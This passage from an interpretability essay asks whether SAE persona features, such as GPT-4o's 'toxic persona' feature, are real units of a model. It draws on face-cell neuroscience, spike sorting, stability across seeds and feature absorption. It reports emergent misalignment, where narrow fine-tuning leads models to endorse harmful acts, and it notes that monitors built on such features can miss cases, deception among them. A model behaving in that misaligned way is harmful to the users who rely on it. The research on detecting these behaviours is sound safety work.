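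Wang and colleagues compared their ten persona features by cosine similarity, which, given these results, is a poor way to tell whether features belong to the same structure. Checking whether the toxic persona and sarcasm features tend to be active on the same tokens or to replace one another would be more informative. Bhalla and colleagues didn't test personas, and their closest example to a speaker's trait is political bias. They also started with concepts that obviously vary along a scale, so we can't infer from their results how many of a model's concepts have this form.

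### Axes and regions in the brain

Concept cells seem to favor dedicated units, but recordings from visual areas of the monkey brain fit the middle view better. Macaques have several face patches, small areas of the temporal lobe whose cells respond more to faces than to other objects. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, described each face as a point in a space with many dimensions, such as the width of the nose and the texture of the skin. They found that a cell's firing rate was proportional to the face's position along a single axis in that space. She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, write this axis code as

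*r* = **c** · **f** + *c*₀,

where *r* is the cell's response, **f** lists the features of the face, **c** gives the cell's preferred axis and *c*₀ is a constant.

Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece* gives the example of a cell whose axis combines nose width and eye size, so it doesn't respond to changes in the lips. Suppose such a cell fires at 10 + 2*n* + *e* spikes per second, where *n* and *e* measure how far nose width and eye size exceed the average. It would fire at 16 spikes per second for a face with a wide nose and average eyes (*n* = 3, *e* = 0), and also for one with an average nose and very large eyes (*n* = 0, *e* = 6). Chang and Tsao confirmed that very different faces could make a cell fire at the same rate. A researcher who had tested this cell with only the first face and a few dozen ordinary ones might have mistaken it for a concept cell.

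No single cell of this kind identifies a face, but a few hundred together allow a detailed reconstruction. Chang and Tsao's space had 50 dimensions, so without noise any 50 cells with independent axes would be enough, just as either of the two dictionaries can describe the plane.

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, object that Chang and Tsao never said what result would have counted against them. With 50 dimensions, perhaps some axis will fit almost any cell, and a space built from pictures of round fruit might have worked as well. They add that monkeys are poor at telling individual faces apart. Destroying the cortex around many of the face patches on both sides of the brain barely affects monkeys' recognition of individuals, but severely impairs their ability to judge where another animal is looking. Researchers can therefore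 decode identity from cells that contribute little to recognizing it. The information claim doesn't establish the use claim, whether for subspaces or for single units.

Later work answers part of the objection. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. The axis that described a cell's responses to objects explained none of the variation in its responses to faces, so not every axis explains how a cell responds to faces. They also cite earlier work in which electrical stimulation of face patches distorted the perception of faces but not of other objects. This is evidence that face patches play a causal role in seeing faces, though not necessarily in identifying them.

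Farther along the visual pathway, in the areas where researchers find concept cells, some neurons instead respond to groups of similar objects. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, recorded from patients who viewed 500 pictures in 50 categories. They used activity in the visual cortex to build a two-dimensional map on which similar objects lie close together. Of 928 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, 106 (11%) responded only to objects in one region of the map. Each region covered about 2% to 7% of the map and typically contained 20 to 30 pictures from 10 to 15 categories.

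Region coding could explain part of what looks like selectivity for categories. In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025), 82 neurons responded to more than one category of object, and for 45 of them those categories were neighbors on a similar map. One neuron that responded to chairs also responded to a picture from the category "apple" that showed an indoor scene and lay among the chairs on the map. Only 3.2% of the neurons followed an axis, less than the 5% expected by chance.

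Region coding doesn't explain the other 37 neurons, which responded to categories in separate parts of the map. A map of visual features also can't explain why the Halle Berry neuron responded to her printed name. The exact outlines of the regions depend on the method used to compress many features into two dimensions, although Cao, Brunner and colleagues got similar results with other methods.

An SAE feature resembles both kinds of neuron. Its encoder computes a position along an axis, but the feature is active only above a threshold. For vectors of length one, a threshold at a cosine of 0.9 admits only the region within 26° of the feature's direction. Artificial networks can also develop region coding without an SAE. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) found it in the units of a face-recognition network. When they removed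 all the units that responded to several people, the network still told faces apart about as well as before.

### An axis can change within a fraction of a second

Shi, Bi and colleagues found that face cells change their axes over time, contrary to the axis code's assumption that each cell keeps the same one. For about the first 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, a cell's axis for faces pointed the same way as its axis for objects, toward the features that make something look like a face. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the code for faces changed across the whole population. In one face patch, 62% of cells clearly reversed their tuning along the main dimensions, and many became sensitive to finer details. Their responses to other objects didn't change in this way.

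The researchers trained one decoder on the early responses and another on the late ones. Each could reconstruct faces from responses in its own period but failed completely on those from the other. She, Benna and colleagues had already found a related change in two of three face areas, where a cell's axis for familiar faces started out close to its axis for unfamiliar ones and diverged after one or two tenths of a second.

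These results make it hard to give each cell a fixed label, since the same cell helps detect a face and then helps tell faces apart. The choice of axes still affects how well the population performs each task. The early code identified faces better with only a few cells, while the late code did better with many.

Something similar may happen in language models. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) measured Qwen 3 32B's activity along a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters, during a conversation in which the model gradually came to describe itself as conscious. In one version, they held the model close to the assistant end whenever it was writing, which barely changed its activity on the user's words. They infer that during the user's turns the direction tracks the user instead of the model's own persona. The experiment used one model and one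 conversation, and they call it preliminary. If they are right, a persona direction means different things at different points in one chat, and anyone using it to monitor a model would have to account for whose words the model is processing.

### One gateway or a persona space

Beckmann and Butlin ask whether a persona could count as an individual mind, so they need to know if a model's personas have natural boundaries. They consider three compatible hypotheses about personas.

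According to the gateway hypothesis, a single direction controls access to a wide range of behavior that the model can already produce. Results from fine-tuning on one narrow task support this. A model trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files also named Hitler as a dinner guest, which the training could hardly have taught it. Beckmann and Butlin also point out that steering works best in the middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as one would expect if the direction worked like an early switch. This is weaker evidence, because any direction whose effect depends on later layers would show the same pattern, including an arbitrary axis through a persona plane.

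The persona-space hypothesis is closer to the middle view. It holds that a model's character at a given moment depends on its position along several directions. The main evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activation vectors for each role. Four principal components explained 70% of the variance among the roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The first component, which the paper interprets as distance from the default assistant, was very similar in all three models.

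A space with four to 19 main dimensions is tiny compared with the thousands available, but the number depends on the roles and on the 70% cutoff. *PersonaManifold* (2026) puts the dimension at 15 to 23 in three other models and finds that the space is curved, with professions such as teacher and doctor in dense clusters and fictional characters more spread out. Principal components also depend on the examples, so a different set of characters can produce different axes through the same space. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), the first component runs between a persona that refuses and one that is frustrated, the second separates personas from Chinese and Indian culture, and the third contrasts styles, such as emoji and capital letters.

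The third hypothesis is that persona space contains stable regions that a model tends to fall into and has difficulty leaving. Beckmann and Butlin are most confident about a region for the helpful assistant. They also see evidence for an "evil" region, because fine-tuning on bad medical advice and fine-tuning on reckless advice about extreme sports produce highly correlated misalignment directions. If such regions exist, personas have natural boundaries, but the units are regions rather than directions. A feature like the toxic persona would then be a good indicator that the model is in the evil region, but it would not define that region.

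### How many directions carry persona variation

The amplification account of emergent misalignment concerns movement toward a villain. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether fine-tuning on insecure code also changes the shape of the space itself. They gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 prompts that each assigned it a persona, recorded the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, and measured how many directions carried the variation among personas. Their measure is the participation ratio,

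PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. If four components have a variance of 1 each, PR is 16/4 = 4. If the variances are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the total is the same but PR falls to 16/10 = 1.6.

At the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower in the model trained on insecure code than in the original. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than in a control model trained on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the two fine-tuned models differed by only about half a percentage point. Costa and Vicente trained each version once, so another run could give a different result.

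PR depends only on the differences between personas, so it wouldn't have changed if fine-tuning had simply added the same villain direction to every persona. Its drop near the output suggests that fine-tuning did something else as well. The model's answers also suggest this. When GPT-4o answered a moral questionnaire in the roles of 100 different people, it chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time. That share rose to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. Original models playing an explicitly toxic character rated care and fairness low, whereas most of the insecure-code models, answering without a role, rated nearly everything highly. Costa and Vicente conclude that the model partly loses its ability to keep characters apart, perhaps in addition to shifting toward a darker one.

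These results only partly support the middle view. They suggest that a single feature misses some of what fine-tuning does to personas. But rotating the axes doesn't change PR, so we can use it to estimate how many directions carry persona variation but not to identify which of them, if any, are the right ones.

### Why some directions might still be special

A realist about persona features can accept that personas occupy a subspace and still hold that some directions in it are privileged. Each layer applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, and each neuron takes its input from one direction. The next layer may therefore respond differently to different directions in the subspace, even if the data fill it evenly.

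The macaque face patches offer a biological hint that some axes through face space are better than others. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) reports an experiment that swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies in realistic pictures of monkeys. Most neurons responded to local features and showed very little selectivity for combinations. If every axis were equally good, most cells should prefer arbitrary mixtures of features from all over the face.

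The most relevant measurements for language models come from Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected how the speaker was described. Nadaf used many such differences to extract a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, including code and sports.

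The subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical and two random subspaces would score 0.0008. This corresponds to an angle of about 45° between them, so they overlap far more than chance would predict but are far from identical. Removing the subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. The intervention also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked more than a persona.

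The evidence so far supports a real subspace without favoring any direction inside it. But Nadaf also measured how sharply the model's loss rises when its weights change along different directions. A few of the eight persona-related directions accounted for most of the effect, with a participation ratio of 3.55 out of a possible 8, compared with 7.12 for eight random directions. This counts against the idea that the persona directions are all interchangeable.

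This does not yet show that persona features are the right units. The eight directions are combinations of weights that Nadaf derived from models already fine-tuned on bad advice, and they are not the same as the subspace of activity. Unequal sensitivity also distinguishes some directions from others without showing what they mean. A plane could be twice as sensitive horizontally as vertically and contain no separate characters. Nadaf studied a single model and didn't compare the sensitive directions with SAE features.

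A sharper test would push the model's activity by the same amount at every angle in a persona plane and record how much the later layers change. In the example with two dictionaries, an equal response at all angles would mean that neither dictionary is better. Separate peaks at 0°, 120° and 240° would favor the first dictionary. A smooth rise and fall around the circle would show only that the model is more sensitive along one axis.

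Researchers could also steer along directions between two known features. In GPT-4o, for example, the toxic persona feature almost never produced satirical answers, while a sarcasm feature often did. If steering halfway between them made each answer mildly satirical, the two features would look like points on a continuum. If each answer instead sounded like either a plain villain or a satirist, and the proportions changed abruptly at some angle, the model itself would have a boundary there. Researchers would have to examine individual answers, because the average rate of satire could be the same in both cases. An abrupt change would support persona regions more than privileged directions, since a region can contain many directions.

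The most direct test would compare the ten main persona features with thousands of rotated sets of ten directions in the subspace those features span. All of these sets contain the same information, so if the middle view is right, many of the rotated sets should detect misaligned models on new prompts, and produce distinct kinds of misbehavior under steering, about as well as the original ten. If the original features clearly outperformed nearly all the rotated sets on tests not used to select those features, the realist would have good evidence that those particular directions matter.

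## Whether the same features return when training is repeated

The toxic persona feature comes from a single SAE, so one test is to train another from a different random seed and see whether the feature returns. If GPT-4o has a toxic persona direction, finding it shouldn't depend on an SAE's starting weights. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with spike sorting, which assigns the spikes in electrode recordings to separate neurons. They can simulate recordings in which the right answer is known and check whether sorting results that agree are also correct.

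### Agreement among spike-sorting programs

Spike-sorting software groups recorded spikes by features such as their shape, and each group becomes a unit. In *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting* (2020), Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues ran six such programs on the same 15-minute recording from a mouse's brain. The programs found between 187 and 628 units each, 2,031 in total, and only 33 appeared in all six results.

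The criterion for agreement was fairly lenient. If two units have *n*₁ and *n*₂ spikes, and *m* of these coincide to within 0.4 milliseconds, their agreement score is

*m* / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − *m*),

and a score of 0.5 counts as a match. Two units with 100 spikes each would match if 67 of their spikes coincided.

The figure of 33 out of 2,031 makes the disagreement look worse than it was. The total appears to be the sum of the six outputs, so a neuron that every program found counts six times. All six programs could have agreed on at most 187 units, the number found by the program that found the fewest, though 33 out of 187 is still low.

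In a simulated recording of 250 neurons, all six programs agreed on 139 units. Nearly every false unit appeared in only one program's output, and no program shared more than four of its false units with another. Kilosort2, the most accurate program, detected 245 of the neurons well but also reported 147 false units. Comparing its output with that of other programs would have exposed almost all of those false units.

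It is riskier to conclude that a unit is false because only one program found it. Buccino and colleagues warn that comparing fewer than four programs can wrongly reject a significant fraction of real neurons, and neurons with weak signals are the easiest to miss. De Preter, Leimer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative analysis of spike-sorters in large-scale brainstem recordings*, ran five programs on recordings from six rats, then checked the units by hand. They accepted 74% of the units that at least two programs had found, but only 22% of those that a single program had found. Because 487 of the 671 units were found by a single program, such units still made up about 44% of those accepted. Hand-checking is also fallible. Two experts who checked the same output for Buccino and colleagues agreed on 226 of the 351 units that either of them accepted.

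Retraining an SAE from a new seed repeats the same method with the same assumptions. If those assumptions cause an error, the error will probably recur in every run. Agreement across seeds should therefore count for less than agreement across different spike sorters, the programs that assign recorded electrical spikes to individual neurons.

### Thirty percent on Llama 3 8B

In the best-known retraining result, Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two with about 32,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%.

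The paper's definition of "shared" is strict. An algorithm pairs every feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize total similarity. It does this once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active. A feature counts as shared only if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

Paulo and Belrose then trained more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. If every feature had the same 42% chance of returning in each new SAE, independently of the others, only about 1% of features would be missing from all eight of the other SAEs. In fact, about 35% were missing. So features differ greatly in how likely they are to return, and the average return rate is a poor predictor of whether any particular feature will.

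Many of the features that didn't return were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity from that description with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE (cosine similarity 0.10) was active on short strings of characters inside longer words. A feature can therefore have a clear label and still not return, which matters for persona features because much of their appeal is that people can easily name them.

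Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE provides a useful way to divide a model's activity rather than a universal list of the features the model uses.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the average with a separate number for each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. Taking one SAE as the reference, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to a given feature. The feature's reappearance rate is

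*p* = *X* / *N*,

where *X* is that count and *N* is 95. A feature with a counterpart in 76 of the other SAEs has a reappearance rate of 0.8.

The mean rate was about 0.75, but relatively few features were near it. Many returned in almost every SAE, and a smaller group returned in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. For this layer, they report 52% stable and 10% unstable in one comparison, and 45% stable and 8% unstable in another. Longer training helped only up to a point, since about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

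The researchers tested how much stable and unstable features matter by removing them from the SAE's reconstruction. Stable features are active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. The researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than makes up for this difference. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction much more, and it also hurt GPT-2's next-token predictions much more when the researchers fed the damaged reconstruction back into the model. Some of this is expected, because SAE training rewards good reconstruction and should push every run toward the directions that contribute most to it. The effect on GPT-2's predictions is more informative, since the SAE's loss doesn't include them.

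Unstable features tend to respond to surface patterns, such as words that begin with "Tro" or contain "wr", while stable features more often respond to phrases and meanings, such as "no longer", reflexive pronouns, or descriptions of characters and their roles in stories and films. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

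Unstable features are not just noise, however, because their directions as a group occupy roughly the same part of the activation space in every SAE, and that part is smaller than the one stable features occupy. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different seeds often produce different directions within a shared subspace. They reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 returned only about a quarter of the time, although they were just as real as the other 80, which returned almost every time and closely matched the true directions.

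This supports the middle view, but less directly than the word "subspace" suggests. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features in GPT-2 effectively use 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for stable features. A persona subspace would presumably have far fewer dimensions. The finding shows that unstable features share a large region across seeds, but it doesn't show that each one belongs to a small, reproducible plane of related concepts.

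### Why one study finds 30% and another 75%

The two headline figures measure roughly the same thing. A mean reappearance rate of 0.75 means that, on average, 75% of the features in one SAE have a counterpart in another. But the studies differ in model, dictionary size, part of the network examined and matching rule. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger SAEs, and their Llama SAEs were eight times as large as those for GPT-2.

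Model and dictionary size can't explain the whole gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, almost the same setting in which Paulo and Belrose found 42% overlap. In layer 7, 57% of the features were stable, so the mean reappearance rate must have been at least 54%. Training time doesn't explain this difference either. Both groups found that longer training increases agreement, but Paulo and Belrose found less agreement even though they trained on 8 billion tokens and Gerasimov and colleagues normally used one billion.

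Two differences remain plausible explanations. The first is that Gerasimov and colleagues studied the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, while Paulo and Belrose mainly studied feedforward blocks. The second is how they matched features. The one-to-one pairing is probably unimportant, because both groups found that taking each feature's nearest neighbor gives almost the same result. But Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions. Two features can have the same decoder direction but be active on different tokens, and only the stricter rule is likely to distinguish them.

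The type of SAE matters too. The table gives Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 at similar levels of sparsity.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 9.8% | 52% |

The L1 SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the activity least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK more dependent on the seed. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, instead found TopK among the most consistent types on Pythia 160M, with a score of about 0.80. They use this to argue that researchers can largely fix instability.

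Their score is the average cosine between paired features, so it can't be compared directly with the share of features that return. If 75% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.35, the average would be 0.80. The score also covers the whole dictionary, including features that are almost never active, and their L1 SAE had more of those. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, mention inactive features as a possible cause of the conflict but leave the question open. The disagreement matters for persona features because Wang and colleagues used a TopK SAE for GPT-4o.

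### What a returning feature proves

Chance cannot explain a high reappearance rate. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions nearly always have a cosine between −0.11 and 0.11, so a cosine of 0.7 is far too high to be a coincidence, even with 16,384 candidates to choose from.

Finding the same feature in repeated runs does not rule out a bias that all the runs share. Training would push every SAE on the imaginary animal-drawing network to learn a giraffe feature, so that feature would return from every seed even though the network doesn't use it as a unit. The runs in these studies share their training text, layer, sparsity rule and usually the order of the data.

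As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same settings. The share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic descriptions could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found with other random networks. This suggests that the text and the SAE's training rule are not enough to make features return, and that something GPT-2 learned is also necessary. What it learned could still be a set of separate variables that the SAE combines, as in the giraffe example.

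The 0.7 threshold causes a subtler problem because it counts two directions as a match even when they are almost 46° apart. Suppose a dictionary has four features in a persona plane, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and each new seed rotates the whole set at random. Every feature will have a counterpart within 45°, which means a cosine of at least 0.707. All four would therefore have a reappearance rate of 100%, even though their directions are arbitrary. A high rate at this threshold is weak evidence for the uniqueness claim.

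Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, considered a similar possibility and compared when matched features are active in SAEs for Pythia-70m, a smaller model in the same family. A stable feature's activity had a median correlation of 0.90 with that of its best match, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. If the matches were only nearby directions in a shared plane, we would expect them to be active on noticeably different tokens. At least in this model, most stable features seem to return as the same feature rather than as a rough neighbor.

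The most demanding test is whether matched features have the same effect on the model's output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution, separately removed that of its match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Depending on the setting, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, compared with none when the second SAE had random directions. Li also made copies of SAEs with identical directions but shuffled activation rules. None of those pairs passed, although their directions had a cosine of 1 and would count as perfect matches in a comparison of directions alone.

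Preserving a model's output doesn't seem to be enough to determine which features an SAE learns. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained some SAEs only to preserve GPT-2's output, without requiring them to reconstruct its activation vectors. Two such SAEs with different seeds learned quite different features. Ordinary L1 SAEs learned similar features across seeds, as did SAEs that also had to reproduce the activity of later layers. However, the output-only SAEs may have worked through pathways that GPT-2 doesn't normally use.

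A feature that fails to return may still be real, as the 20 artificial features in a plane were. In another example, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data with 80 true ones. The learned features matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77, because each run could use its extra features to represent the same true ones in several ways. Rare features also match less closely between runs. In Pythia 160M, the rarest group of features, active on at most 2.4 tokens in a million, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.96 for the most common group.

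### Training SAEs to agree

Several researchers have tried to make SAEs more consistent between runs. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every direction to be exactly or nearly a weighted average of real data points, and report much better agreement between runs on vision models. Brzozowski and Chung found that this agreement came from initialization, because Archetypal SAEs normally start with identical directions in every run. When they used random starting directions on Pythia 160M, separate runs converged toward each other more slowly than runs of ordinary TopK SAEs did.

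The same problem exists in public collections. Paulo and Belrose learned from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Finding a persona feature in several of those SAEs would be weaker evidence that the feature is real than it seemed.

In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung tied each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction, which improved agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often across them. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Some of its features drifted during that training toward directions that reappear less often, so less stable directions may be useful for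 reconstruction. Pooling seems the most promising of these methods for persona research because it selects features that have already recurred and doesn't force the runs to agree, but it can't remove a bias that all the pooled SAEs share.

### No known reappearance rate for a persona feature

No published study seems to have measured how often any persona feature reappears when training is repeated, including the toxic persona feature (#10) in GPT-4o. The closest to a repetition is Vetter and colleagues' work on four open-weight models. In all four, fine-tuning that caused misalignment amplified features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, and suppressed features for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. This gives some support to the general account of emergent misalignment. But the researchers sorted the top features into these categories by hand from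 their descriptions, and two features can both be about sarcasm without being the same unit.

Judging by the results for GPT-2, #10 would probably return if training were repeated. It resembles the stable features in that it is active on quotations from many different characters, not on a fragment of spelling. It also has a large effect on behavior, though the evidence for that comes from steering. This guess relies on results from a far smaller model and dictionary.

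The effect of rarity on whether a feature returns may depend more on how many times the feature was active during training than on its frequency per token. With 64 of 2.1 million features active on each token, the average feature in the GPT-4o dictionary is active on about 30 tokens in a million, compared with about 3,900 for GPT-2. But OpenAI trained the GPT-4o SAE on about 136 billion tokens, so an average feature was active roughly 4 million times during training, about the same as in the GPT-2 experiment.

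A first check wouldn't require retraining. Lim and colleagues found that six statistics from a single SAE predict which features will return. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbors in the dictionary. To the researchers' surprise, features in crowded regions returned more often than isolated ones. Feature #10 is fairly distant from the other nine persona features, but it may have closer neighbors among the dictionary's 2.1 million features, which OpenAI could check. The predictions were less accurate for a different family of models, so they would be a poor substitute for retraining and checking whether the feature returns.

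A real test could use far fewer than 96 SAEs. If #10 returned in five out of five new ones, we could be 95% confident that its true reappearance rate was at least 55%, and ten out of ten would raise that lower bound to 74%. Given the problems with the 0.7 threshold, researchers should also report the actual cosines, check that the matched features are active on the same tokens, and repeat the steering experiments with each match. They could do all this first with one of the open-weight models, where training is much cheaper.

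If #10 didn't return, the next step would be to check whether a few features in the new dictionary could be combined to reconstruct it. Suppose the two closest features were perpendicular and each had a cosine of 0.6 with #10. Neither would count as a match, but together they would account for 0.6² + 0.6² = 72% of its squared length. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two random directions would account for about 0.02%. Such a result would favor a persona subspace over a single persona feature. If no small group of features came close, and repeating the whole search turned up nothing that behaved like #10, it would be hard to argue that #10 is a unit of GPT-4o. A return would be less conclusive, because a combination of units that suited the SAE training objective would also return.

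## Whether features survive a change of dictionary size, sparsity or data

Retraining an SAE from a new seed leaves its dictionary size, sparsity and training text unchanged. Researchers choose all three. A different team could reasonably have given GPT-4o's SAE half a million features instead of 2.1 million, or 200 active features per token instead of 64. If the toxic persona feature (#10) is a unit of GPT-4o, it should not depend on those choices.

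### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* using features for the first letter of a word, where the correct answer is always known. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, two features together covered words that start with L, one active on capital L and the other on lowercase l.

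A split like this does little harm because both features are easy to find, but absorption is more troublesome. In another SAE for the same model, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". A separate "short" feature was active instead, and its direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. That component was about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so the component contributed roughly the same amount. When the researchers removed the component, ablating the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's answer about the first letter.

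The model therefore had the information, but someone watching the "starts with S" feature would have missed it. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They warn that absorption makes SAE features unreliable for tasks that require catching every case, such as detecting deception.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

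Suppose every gangster in a collection of text is a villain, but not every villain is a gangster. The model has two perpendicular unit vectors, *v* for "villain" and *g* for "gangster". A villain who is not a gangster produces the activation *v*, and a gangster produces *v* + *g*.

An SAE with one feature for each direction has to activate both features to reconstruct a gangster, so the coefficients add up to 2. If the gangster feature's direction were *v* + *g* instead, the villain feature could stay inactive on gangsters. The reconstruction would still be exact, and the coefficients would add up to 1.

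Chanin and colleagues prove that every step toward the second arrangement lowers the loss. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The gangster feature's direction is *g* + δ*v*, and on a gangster the villain feature's coefficient is 1 − δ. The reconstruction stays exact, because

(1 − δ)*v* + (*g* + δ*v*) = *v* + *g*.

If a fraction *p* of tokens involves gangsters and a fraction *q* involves other villains, the average sum of the coefficients is

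*p*(2 − δ) + *q*.

This average falls as δ rises, so training favors full absorption. With *p* = 1% and *q* = 4%, it drops from 0.06 to 0.05. The proof allows the direction *v* + *g* to be longer than 1. If the SAE must keep every direction at length 1, the gangster coefficient becomes √2 and the average only falls to 0.054, but training still favors absorption. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption frees one of its *k* places for another feature. The researchers found absorption in TopK SAEs too.

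Absorption is weaker when the two concepts are less tightly linked. In a simulation where the strength of the broad concept varied, its feature usually stayed slightly active alongside the narrow one, with a coefficient of about 0.2 instead of 1. When the narrow concept appeared without the broad one 5% of the time, the broad feature's coefficient fell only to 0.67. Persona traits are rarely as tightly linked as "short" and the letter S, so partial absorption seems more likely for them than complete absorption.

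### What could happen to a toxic persona

Feature #10 is active on quotations from many kinds of morally questionable characters, so a larger dictionary might split it into separate features for gangsters, bigots and cult leaders. That would be fairly harmless if researchers noticed the split, since they could monitor all of these features together.

Absorption might make #10 inactive on gangsters without changing its direction, the passages that activate it most strongly or, therefore, its label. OpenAI's dictionary could already have such gaps. The feature's average activity perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models, but this doesn't rule out gaps, because the average can rise even if the feature stays inactive on one type of villain.

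The sarcasm features (#89, #31 and #55) may already result from a split, since they differ largely in setting, such as advice or fiction. Suppose GPT-4o has a single sarcasm direction *s*, and each feature combines *s* with a different setting direction, all perpendicular to one another. If *s* accounts for 33% of the squared length of each feature's direction, any two of the features have a cosine of 0.33, the value Wang and colleagues found for #31 and #55. The dictionary might then contain no feature for sarcasm in general, even though the model represents it.

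Steering with #31 led to factual errors and steering with #89 did not, but the settings could account for that difference, so it doesn't settle the question. A test that Chanin and colleagues used for letters would be more informative. They trained a simple classifier on the best single feature for a letter, then on the best two, and counted a split if the second feature clearly improved the score. With labeled sarcastic passages from many contexts, the same test would show whether the three features are pieces of what people call sarcasm, but not that GPT-4o represents sarcasm as one thing.

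Some feature splits are unavoidable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a single feature in a standard SAE can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates all its cases from everything else. For example, if polite villains lie at (−2, 0), ordinary speakers at (0, 0) and crude villains at (2, 0), any flat boundary with both kinds of villain on one side has the ordinary speakers on that side too. An SAE would need at least two features for these villains, even if the model's later layers treated them alike.

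### Stitching dictionaries together

Feature splitting suggests that a larger dictionary is a more detailed version of a smaller one. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between dictionaries, which they call stitching. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2, and two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

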